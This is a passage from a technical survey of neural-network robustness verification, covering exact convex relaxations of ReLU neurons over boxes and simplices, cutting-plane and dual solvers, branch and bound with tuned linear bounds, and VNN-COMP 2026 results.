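Inputs raised before the crossing do not appear in the inequality. A pair of I and h is valid when v(I) ≥ 0 and v(I) − aₕ < 0. In the two-input example, raising x₁ and then x₂ takes the sum from −2 to 1 to 2. The sum crosses zero when x₁ rises, so I contains only x₂, v(I) = 1, and the inequality is y ≤ x₂ + x₁. Raising x₂ first leaves I empty and gives y ≤ 2x₁.

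*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, by Christian Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, proves that these inequalities, the two lower bounds and the box together describe the hull exactly. Each inequality corresponds to an edge of the box along which the sum changes sign. Different orders can share the same edge, so there are usually fewer than n! inequalities, but the number can still grow exponentially. If all n weights are non-zero, it lies between n and

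⌈n/2⌉ · (n choose ⌈n/2⌉).

The upper limit is 1,260 for ten inputs and about 5 · 10³⁰ for a hundred. Some neurons reach it.

### Finding the most violated inequality

No verifier can list that many inequalities, but it rarely needs more than a few. Given a point that a solver proposes, it only has to find the inequality that the point violates most. This search is called separation, and for the hull it reduces to a simple minimization problem. The verifier chooses an amount tᵢ between 0 and aᵢ for each input i so that the amounts add up to u and the sum of sᵢtᵢ is as small as possible. That smallest sum equals the height of the roof at the point. To find it, the verifier goes through the inputs in increasing order of sᵢ and takes as much as it can from each until the total reaches u.

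Suppose the neuron is y = ReLU(4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 5), with all inputs between 0 and 1, and the proposed point has x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4). Here u = 5. The cheapest five units are three from x₂, one from x₄ and one of the two from x₃, which gives

y ≤ 3x₂ + x₄ + x₃ = 1.5.

The true output is 0.6. The triangle relaxation takes the same fraction u/(u − l) of every input, regardless of how much that input adds to the bound, which gives an upper bound of 2.8 here. A proposed point with y = 2.5 therefore satisfies the triangle relaxation but violates the new inequality.

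Sorting the inputs takes time proportional to n log n, but a weighted-median algorithm takes only linear time without sorting. The hull can be much tighter than the triangle. For example, if n inputs have weight 1 and the constant is −n/2, setting half the inputs to 0 and half to 1 makes the sum, including the constant, 0. At that point the triangle allows an output as high as n/4, while the hull allows only 0.

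Anderson and colleagues originally described the relaxation with one extra variable δ, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Their constraints are

y ≤ Σ aᵢsᵢ + v(I)·δ, summed over i in I, for every subset I of the inputs.

The empty set and the full set give the two constraints that earlier mixed-integer encodings used. If δ can be anything between 0 and 1, those two alone give the triangle relaxation, and all 2ⁿ constraints give the hull. Separation is even simpler in this form, because the set for the most violated constraint contains exactly the inputs with sᵢ < δ. Under mild conditions, none of the constraints is redundant. In an extended version, Anderson and colleagues generalise the construction to the maximum of several affine functions, which covers max pooling.

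### Proofs that the triangle cannot give

In the network of Yang and colleagues, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation both fail to prove y₂ > y₁, where y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The hull of y₁ has the upper bounds

y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁  and  y₁ ≤ 1 − x₂.

With the first of these, y₂ − y₁ ≥ x₂ + 1.5 ≥ 0.5, which is the true minimum.

The hull also handles the example that motivated k-ReLU in the previous section, where x₅ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), x₆ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the property is x₅ + 2x₆ ≤ 4. The separate hulls of the two neurons include x₅ ≤ 1 + x₂ and x₆ ≤ 1 − x₂. Both inequalities keep x₂, which cancels when we add them, so x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2. Adding x₆ ≤ 2 proves the property without any joint relaxation.

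### Propagation and added cuts

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on the hull. FastC2V extends DeepPoly in five steps:

1. Run backsubstitution as usual. This gives a bound and the input at which the linear bounds attain it.
2. Go forward from that input and set every neuron to the value of the linear bound that backsubstitution used for it.
3. At each unstable neuron, run the separation procedure on these values.
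4. If the values violate an inequality of the hull, replace the neuron's upper line with that inequality.
5. Run backsubstitution again and keep the better of the two results.

On the network of Yang and colleagues, backsubstitution gives −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = −1. The upper line sets y₁ to 1 there, which violates y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ = 0. Replacing the upper line with this inequality and running backsubstitution again gives 0.5, which proves the property. The gain is often smaller. In a four-ReLU example from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, the upper bound falls from 4 to 3.83, while the true maximum is 3.

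FastC2V keeps only one upper bound per neuron, and a replacement that is tighter at one input may be looser at another. Repeating the procedure did not improve the results, probably for this reason.

OptC2V uses linear programming instead. It solves the linear program with the triangle relaxation, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves it again. The added inequalities are called cuts. OptC2V adds three rounds of cuts for every bound, including the bounds on hidden neurons.

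Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both verifiers on seven of the networks from the kPoly experiments, with the same radii and images. The table gives the number of certified images, with the average time per image in brackets. The kPoly counts come from the kPoly paper. The last column gives the number of images on which a gradient attack found no error.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle, by linear programming | OptC2V | kPoly | No error found |
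|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (9 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 182 (1.4 s) | 269 (19 s) | 223 (386 s) | 384 (759 s) | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 292 (2.4 s) | 477 (25 s) | 344 (218 s) | 601 (403 s) | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5 s) | 242 (23 s) | 436 (55 s) | 347 | 746 |
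| MNIST, ConvBig | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle relaxation on six of the seven networks and took less time on all seven. The linear programs in the triangle relaxation's column also bound every hidden neuron, so they correspond to the optimal method of Salman and colleagues. Using one well-chosen inequality per neuron therefore usually certified more images than solving the triangle relaxation to optimality.

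OptC2V did better than kPoly on five networks and slightly worse on the other two. The kPoly runs used different hardware, so the running times do not show which method is faster. On the 9 × 200 network, OptC2V needed almost an hour per image. It spent most of that time solving linear programs at every neuron, which the triangle relaxation also requires.

The gain over DeepPoly on ConvBig depends on the implementation, because Singh and colleagues had certified 711 images with their own version of DeepPoly, more than FastC2V did here. On the convolutional networks, very small weights made the linear programs numerically unstable, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set weights and bounds below 10⁻⁵ to zero for the two methods based on linear programming. These methods therefore analysed slightly different networks, and their counts on these networks do not strictly prove results about the original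 ones.

### Dual solvers for graphics processors

General-purpose solvers run mainly on CPUs and become slow as networks grow. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues instead solve the dual of the hull relaxation, using the formulation with the variable δ. As in the earlier dual methods, any non-negative multipliers on the constraints give a valid lower bound. Computing this bound is easy because the minimisation sets each hidden variable to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

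The difficulty is that exponentially many constraints need exponentially many prices. Their first solver, Active Set, stores prices for the constraints of the triangle relaxation and for a few others, and treats all remaining prices as zero. It repeats three operations:

- It computes the minimising values of the network's variables for the current prices.
- It raises the price of each stored constraint that these values violate, lowers the price of the others, and resets any negative price to zero.
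- At fixed intervals, it runs the separation procedure on the current values and adds the most violated constraint of every neuron to the active set.

In the main experiments, Active Set spent 500 iterations on the triangle relaxation alone. It then added two constraints per neuron every 450 iterations, up to a limit of seven. The bounds depend heavily on which constraints are added. When De Palma and colleagues added random ones, the bounds were barely better than the triangle relaxation's.

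Active Set uses more memory with every constraint it adds. A second solver, Saddle Point, avoids this by storing only a few weighted sums of the constraints' dual variables for each layer, which are all the calculation needs. Each iteration moves part of the way towards a solution in which at most one constraint per neuron has a non-zero dual variable, so updating the sums requires only one new term per neuron. However, the method needs an upper limit on the sum of each neuron's dual variables. If the limit is too low, it excludes the best values, and the bound is still valid but looser than it could be.

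Both solvers consist mostly of the matrix operations that networks use, so graphics processors can bound all neurons of a layer at once. The exception is multiplication by a weight matrix from which a constraint has removed some entries. In a convolutional layer, the removed entries differ from one position of the filter to the next, so De Palma and colleagues wrote a routine that cuts the image into patches and applies the right entries to each. On their test networks, this takes 16 to 64 times less memory and arithmetic than writing out the full matrix.

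They compared the solvers with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 5/255. Gurobi first solved the triangle relaxation and then added one cut per neuron. After 600 iterations on one graphics processor, Active Set produced better bounds on average in about a twentieth of Gurobi's time. Longer runs improved the bounds further and still took a fraction of Gurobi's time. Active Set also produced better bounds than Gurobi in less time when run on an ordinary processor. On an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, Active Set needed 2,500 iterations to gain a similar advantage, and the cuts improved less on the triangle relaxation.

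Better bounds also speed up complete verifiers that work by case splitting. De Palma and colleagues tested this on 100 true properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, which have 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs, and allowed one hour per property. The table shows the average time and the share of properties still undecided after an hour. All rows except the last use the same splitting method.

| How the verifier bounds each case | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
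|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, dual solver | 827 s, 19% | 534 s, 12% | 253 s, 4% |
| Hull, Active Set with 100 iterations | 422 s, 7% | 170 s, 3% | 227 s, 2% |
| Triangle plus one cut per neuron, Gurobi | 949 s, 15% | 762 s, 6% | 800 s, 2% |
| Gurobi's own mixed-integer search, with cuts | 3,228 s, 82% | 2,501 s, 64% | 3,339 s, 91% |

On the base network, Active Set reduced the average number of cases from about 69,000 to 9,500, but tighter bounds did not always save time. When the verifier used the triangle solver for easy cases and 600 iterations of Active Set for hard ones, it averaged 360 seconds on the base network. With 1,650 iterations, it averaged 463 seconds, because the extra time spent on each case outweighed the time saved by having fewer cases. ERAN, a verifier from Singh's group, had an undecided rate two percentage points lower than Active Set's on the base and deep networks,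 but took longer on average on all three networks.

### What the box leaves out

The hull is the tightest convex relaxation of a neuron whose inputs can take every combination of values in a box, as they can in the first layer when the input region is an ℓ∞ ball. Deeper neurons receive the outputs of earlier neurons, which depend on each other and fill only part of their box.

For example, let p = x and q = 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, and let y = ReLU(p + q − 1.2). The ReLU's input is always −0.2, so y is always 0. DeepPoly proves this by backsubstitution, which cancels x. But over the box for p and q, the input ranges from −1.2 to 0.8, and the hull gives y ≤ 0.8p and y ≤ 0.8q. At x = 0.5, these bounds allow y to be as large as 0.4.

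A verifier therefore needs good bounds on each weighted sum as well as the hull. The original formulation of Anderson and colleagues does not include such bounds separately. De Palma and colleagues show that this omission can loosen the result, using a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons. Interval arithmetic bounds one second-layer sum by 3, linear programming with triangles bounds it by 2.25, and the true maximum is 2. With only the interval bounds, the hull gives a lower bound of −1.29 on the output, while the triangle relaxation with the tighter bounds gives −1.23. The true minimum is −1. De Palma and colleagues therefore add the tighter bounds to the hull as constraints, which guarantees that the result is never looser than the triangle relaxation.

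These intermediate bounds take up much of the computation because every hidden neuron needs a lower and an upper bound. OptC2V uses cuts for all of them. De Palma and colleagues use the hull only for the final output, and for each hidden neuron they take the better of the bounds from intervals and from Wong and Kolter's method. Better intermediate bounds could therefore tighten their solvers' results, but would require solving many more optimisation problems.

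The box can also be a poor fit in the first layer. A simplex with n inputs fills only 1/n! of the unit box around it, so the hull over that box covers many inputs that cannot occur.

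## Tuning the bounds and splitting into cases

The relaxations in the last two sections gain precision by using more computation for each bound. The most successful verifiers today mostly keep the linear bounds of DeepPoly and CROWN, which are fast to compute. They tune these bounds for each property and split hard problems into many cases, each of which needs only another fast bound.

### Choosing slopes for the property

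Every lower line y ≥ λx with λ between 0 and 1 is sound for an unstable ReLU. The area rule fixes λ before backsubstitution starts, so it ignores how later layers use the neuron. Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 that computes

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1),  b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2),  y = a − 0.5b + 0.75.

The property to prove is y > 0, and the true minimum of y is 0.25. The second ReLU is stable. The first has inputs from −1 to 3, so it needs a lower line. With the slope left open, backsubstitution gives

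y ≥ (λ − 0.5)(x₁ − x₂) + λ − 0.25 ≥ λ − 0.25 − 2|λ − 0.5|.

| Slope λ | Area between the two lines | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.25 |

The area rule sets λ = 1 and fails to prove the property. A slope of 0.5 leaves twice the area but gives the exact minimum. If the weight of b were −1 instead of −0.5, the best slope would be 1, so no rule that uses only l and u can give the best slope for both networks.

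α-CROWN (2021) treats the slopes as variables and raises the final bound by gradient ascent. In the example, the bound rises as λ falls from 1, and two steps of 0.25 reach the best value. A real network has one slope for every unstable neuron, and a single gradient computation shows how to change all of them. The search can stop at any time, because every setting along the way gives a sound bound. The verifier αβ-CROWN tunes the bounds on hidden neurons together with the final one, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The same idea works for the coefficients of the simplex relaxation, as a later section explains.

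Tuning cannot overcome the single-neuron convex barrier, because the region between any such pair of lines still contains the whole triangle. In Yang and colleagues' network, where y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, no choice of slope lets us prove y₂ > y₁.

### Branch and bound

Splitting y₁ into its two cases does prove it:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0 and y₂ − y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 ≥ 0.5.
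- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ − y₁ = 2x₂ + 2.5 ≥ 0.5.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is not positive, it picks an unstable neuron, creates one case for each sign of the neuron's input, and bounds both. It discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others again. For networks with few inputs, verifiers often split the input box instead of the neurons.

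Making a ReLU affine by splitting into cases does not always improve the bound. In the first example, suppose we split on the sign of z = x₁ − x₂ + 1. For z ≥ 0 we have a = z, so y = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75. The minimum of y over the box is −0.25, the same bound that the area rule gave. It occurs at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where z = −1, so this input is outside the case z ≥ 0.

β-CROWN (2021) brings the missing constraint into backsubstitution through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Subtracting βz cannot raise the expression anywhere in the case z ≥ 0, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

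y ≥ y − βz = (0.5 − β)(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75 − β.

With β = 0.5 this is 0.25, the exact minimum. In the case z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz, and β = 0.5 again gives 0.25. In a deep network, β-CROWN adjusts each split neuron's coefficient by its multiplier when backsubstitution reaches that neuron. Gradient ascent then tunes the multipliers along with the slopes. The calculation still consists mostly of matrix products, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

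The multipliers also make the method complete. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, linear inequalities define each remaining case, and the network is affine within it. By linear programming theory, the best multipliers then give the exact minimum. With exact arithmetic and fully optimised multipliers, each case therefore either has a positive bound or contains a counterexample. Without the multipliers, the bound in the first example would stay at −0.25 or lower however long the verifier ran. Completeness can require 2ᵏ cases for k unstable neurons.

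### RefineZono: fewer bounds, computed by solvers

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced RefineZono, an earlier combination of fast and exact methods that uses optimisation solvers. It runs DeepZ's zonotope analysis and tightens the neurons' intervals as it goes. In the early layers it computes them by mixed-integer programming, which is exact if it finishes. This becomes too slow deeper in the network, so RefineZono switches to linear programming with triangle relaxations, and it can use zonotopes alone in the last layers. It spends most of the solver time on neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights.

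The paper's example has inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

x₅ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  x₆ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  x₇ = x₅ − x₆ + 1,  x₈ = x₅ − x₆ − 1.

The zonotope's lower bounds on x₇ and x₈ are 0.5 and −1.5. Mixed-integer programming raises them to the true values, 1 and −1, and the narrower interval for x₈ shrinks the parallelogram that approximates its ReLU. Linear programming then shows that the first output is at least 3.25 and the second at most 3, so the first is always larger. DeepZ alone gives a lower bound of 1.65 for the first output and an upper bound of 3.6 for the second, which are too loose to prove this.

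Singh and colleagues compared the verifiers on the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images:

| Network | Radius ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.02 | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 0.03 | 17%, 5.8 s | 21%, 20 s | 21%, 550 s |

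RefineZono beat DeepPoly on six of ten networks and tied on the other four. It can also run as a complete verifier. For a hard property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, it split the input region into 6,300 boxes and proved the property on each one in 227 seconds total, more than four times as fast as the best earlier verifier.

### Cutting planes inside the search

Branch and bound can also use the joint constraints from the earlier sections. MN-BaB (2022) adds multi-neuron constraints to each case. GCP-CROWN (Huan Zhang et al., 2022) accepts any linear inequality over the neurons' inputs, outputs and indicators z, where z is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. Each inequality gets its own multiplier, as a split does. GCP-CROWN gets these inequalities, called cuts, from a mixed-integer solver, which may not return any on a large network before time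 runs out.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtain cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, which gives the cut

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

The cut may exclude inputs that occur, but only ones for which the property already holds. Their method, BICCOS, can therefore use the cut in every other case.

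This cut helps little on its own, because if the search split neuron 1 first, every case in the other half already has z₁ = 1 and satisfies it. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still works. If the proof works with only neuron 3 turned off, the cut becomes z₃ = 1 and applies everywhere. BICCOS also merges cuts. Adding z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0 gives z₁ ≤ ½, and since z₁ must be 0 or 1, neuron 1 must be off. Before the main search, BICCOS explores several shallow trees that split different neurons, because a cut from one tree is valid in all the others.

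Zhou and colleagues compared verified accuracy on networks that are mostly trained against attacks. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The last column gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

| Network | ERAN | MN-BaB | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN, solver cuts | BICCOS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 44.5% | – | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
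| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 41.5% | 42.5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 37.5% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 38.0% | – | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |

β-CROWN needed 3.5 seconds per image on the MNIST network, while ERAN needed 136 and certified far fewer images. The ERAN and MN-BaB figures come from earlier papers with different time limits, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that bounding many cases cheaply works better than bounding a few tightly. MN-BaB had three times β-CROWN's time limit and certified less on both networks where it ran.

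On larger residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, solver cuts did not help. β-CROWN proved 119 properties for CIFAR-100 and 135 for Tiny ImageNet. GCP-CROWN, which adds the solver cuts, proved 119 and 134, and BICCOS proved 125 and 140.

### Clipping the input region

Most implementations compute the intervals of the hidden neurons once, before the first split, because updating them in every case would take too long. The relaxation therefore stays looser than it could be in each case. To address this, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the input region using the linear constraints that accumulate during the search.

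Their faster variant, relaxed clipping, keeps the region a box. Given a constraint Σ aⱼxⱼ + c ≤ 0, each input with aᵢ > 0 must satisfy

xᵢ ≤ −(c + the smallest value of Σ aⱼxⱼ over the other inputs)/aᵢ,

and a similar formula raises the lower bound if aᵢ < 0. For the network of Yang and colleagues, the assumption that the property fails gave the constraint 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 0. The formula yields x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ −2/3, the same box that Yang and colleagues found by linear programming. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds again on the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers, this can take 0.3 seconds per case, where a full recomputation takes 10.

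Complete clipping uses the constraint itself instead of a box around the remaining region. Suppose we want an upper bound on x₁ + x₂ in the same example. The clipped box gives −2/3. With a multiplier, the bound is the maximum over the original box of

x₁ + x₂ − β(0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5).

As β changes, the slope of this maximum changes only where a coefficient becomes zero, at β = 2/3 and β = 2. The bound is −1/3 at the first point and −1 at the second. The second bound is exact, and finding it required no solver. With several constraints, the algorithm optimises one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy.

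Clipping reportedly reduces the number of cases by up to 96%, but fewer cases do not always save time. On a benchmark of drone controllers, the number of cases fell from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, according to Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page that collects published results. On networks for databases and video streaming, complete clipping halved the number of cases but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping took 1,194 seconds, according to Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*. The number of proved properties did not change on either benchmark.

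### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs all verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported the αβ-CROWN team's fourth win in a row. αβ-CROWN, which contains α-CROWN, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify, won again in 2025 and 2026.

The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

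| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | Tuned linear bounds, branch and bound, cuts |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | Tuned linear bounds, zonotopes, solvers, branch and bound |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | Zonotopes, branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | Abstraction with techniques from logic solvers |

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Vibecheck received no penalties, while αβ-CROWN received one.

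The αβ-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which may have favoured its tool, although the participants voted on which benchmarks to include. Nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and the two leading tools solved all of those problems. The overall success rate of 94% is therefore weak evidence of how well the tools handle harder networks.

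Comparing SuperSimple, an entry by Konstantin Kaulen, with αβ-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to αβ-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to αβ-CROWN's 1,982. Part of the gap in proofs has other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and several benchmarks leave out problems that plain CROWN can prove.

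The difficulty of a problem depends only loosely on the size of the network:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved by αβ-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet, residual | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
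| Networks from certified training | not listed | 38 of 60 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Some of the aircraft problems once took days, and each now has a time limit of about two minutes. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems change only a single pixel, so solving all 18 does not show that verifiers can handle ordinary ℓ∞ balls on networks of that size. The transformers are tiny but combine several kinds of non-linear operation. On the traffic-sign networks, whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, the tools found counterexamples but did not prove any properties.

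Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Nobody refuted any of these proofs, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples, so false proofs would be hard to expose. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong results or missing counterexamples.

Progress on the residual networks has been slow. In 2026, αβ-CROWN proved 127 properties for CIFAR-100 and 139 for Tiny ImageNet, almost the same numbers as BICCOS did in its original experiments, though the images and hardware may have differed.

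Certification is also a bottleneck for networks from certified training, which should be easy to certify. Kaulen ran αβ-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a wider network had higher accuracy on unaltered images than a narrower one (85.4% against 83.5%) but lower verified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). Timeouts left 14.3% of images undecided for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. That is enough to account for the whole difference in verified accuracy, so we can't tell which network is more robust.

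The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, requiring verifiers to supply proofs that others can check.

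## The exact relaxation of a neuron over a simplex

The box hull allows all of a neuron's inputs to reach their limits at the same time. In some verification problems they cannot, because their sum is also limited. Behl, Kumar and colleagues (2021) derived the exact convex relaxation of a neuron for such inputs in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*. This relaxation has a single upper bound however many inputs the neuron has, while the box hull can need exponentially many inequalities.

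They say earlier work on such problems relied on loose bounds from interval bound propagation, but not all of it did. CROWN had already certified ℓ1 balls with linear bounds in 2018.

### The simplex and the regions that reduce to it

The simplex with m inputs is the set

Δ = {x : xᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and x₁ + … + xₘ ≤ 1}.

The simplex has m + 1 corners: the origin and the unit vectors e₁, …, eₘ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. With two inputs, it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each point x in the simplex is a unique weighted average of the corners, with weight xᵢ on eᵢ and 1 − Σ xᵢ on the origin.

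Behl and colleagues call this set the probability simplex, but that name more often refers to vectors whose entries add up to exactly 1, which is the definition Anderson and colleagues use. Adding an entry equal to 1 minus the sum of the others converts the "at most 1" version into the "exactly 1" version. In the "at most 1" version, however, the origin is a corner, so the formulas below have to include it.

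An ℓ1 ball reduces to a simplex if we split each pixel's change into a positive and a negative part. Let p be the original image and ε the radius, and write

xᵢ = pᵢ + ε(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻),

where the 2m numbers zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ form a point z of a simplex. The changes to the pixels then add up to at most ε, so x lies in the ball. Conversely, every image in the ball comes from some z: if pixel i rises, zᵢ⁺ is its change divided by ε and zᵢ⁻ is 0, and if it falls, the roles swap. For example, suppose that ε = 0.2, the first pixel rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.05. Then z₁⁺ = 0.5 and z₂⁻ = 0.25, and a quarter of the budget remains unused.

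The verifier builds this substitution into the first layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The layer Wx + b becomes W′z + b′, where b′ = Wp + b is its value at the original image. W′ contains each column of W twice, once multiplied by ε and once by −ε. An MNIST image with 784 pixels therefore becomes a point with 1,568 entries.

The second application in Behl and colleagues' paper is text classifiers that use a "bag of words". Such a classifier represents each word in its vocabulary by a vector and a text by the average of its words' vectors. If x lists each word's share of the text, and the columns of a matrix E are the word vectors, the text's representation is Ex. In the text "pizza cheese pizza dough", the shares of "pizza", "cheese" and "dough" are ½, ¼ and ¼. Shares are never negative and add up to 1, so a text of any length corresponds to a point of the simplex, and certifying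 the whole simplex covers every possible text. The simplex is slightly larger than necessary because it also contains points whose entries add up to less than 1, which need not correspond to any text.

The ℓ1 ball can contain impossible inputs too. If a pixel has brightness 0.95 and ε is 0.2, the ball includes an image in which that pixel has brightness 1.15. A certificate for the ball is still valid, but the verifier may fail because of an input that cannot occur.

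Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, encountered this problem with attacks that can set up to t pixels to any permitted brightness. They proved that the convex hull of all such images is the box of valid images intersected with a stretched ℓ1 ball. This ball measures each pixel's change as a fraction of the distance to its limit and restricts the sum of these fractions to at most t. For t = 1, the stretched ball lies inside the box, so single-pixel attacks reduce to a simplex just as the ordinary ℓ1 ball does. For larger t, the ball extends outside the box, and ignoring the box loses precision. Suppose three pixels can raise a score by at most 5, 3 and 1, and the attacker may change two of them. The maximum over the hull is 5 + 3 = 8, but over the stretched ball it is 2 · 5 = 10. The maxima differ even though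 the hull and the stretched ball have nearly the same volume when there are many pixels.

### The theorem and its proof

Take a neuron y = σ(w·x + b) with its inputs in the simplex. The activation σ has to be convex, like the ReLU or softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is a smooth version of the ReLU. At the origin the neuron outputs σ(b), and at the corner eᵢ it outputs σ(wᵢ + b). Behl and colleagues prove that the convex hull of the neuron's graph consists of all points (x, y) with x in Δ and

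y ≥ σ(w·x + b),
y ≤ σ(b) + Σ xᵢ(σ(wᵢ + b) − σ(b)).

The right-hand side of the second line, denoted U(x), is the only affine function that agrees with the neuron at every corner of the simplex. For a ReLU, the first line gives the same lower bounds as the triangle relaxation, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b, so the two relaxations differ only in the upper bound. For softplus, the lower bound is curved, and a verifier that works with linear bounds can replace it with a tangent.

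The proof rests on the fact that a convex function on a simplex is largest at a corner. Let g(x) = σ(w·x + b). This function is convex, so its value at a weighted average of points is at most the weighted average of its values there. Since x is an average of the corners,

g(x) ≤ Σ xᵢ·g(eᵢ) + (1 − Σ xᵢ)·g(0) = U(x).

The average on the right cannot exceed the largest corner value, which proves the fact. The inequality also shows that U is a sound upper bound.

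To show that no tighter relaxation exists, Behl and colleagues compare the maximum of an arbitrary linear function α·x + βy over the neuron's graph with its maximum over the set that the theorem describes. Two closed, bounded convex sets are equal if every linear function has the same maximum on both, and taking the convex hull of the graph does not change these maxima. There are three cases:

- If β > 0, we can rescale the function so that β = 1. On the graph it equals α·x + g(x), which is convex and therefore largest at a corner. On the theorem's set the best choice is y = U(x), which gives the affine function α·x + U(x). It is also largest at a corner, and there U and g agree.
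- If β < 0, the best choice is the smallest possible y, which is g(x) for both sets.
- If β = 0, y has no effect, and both sets allow the same inputs x.

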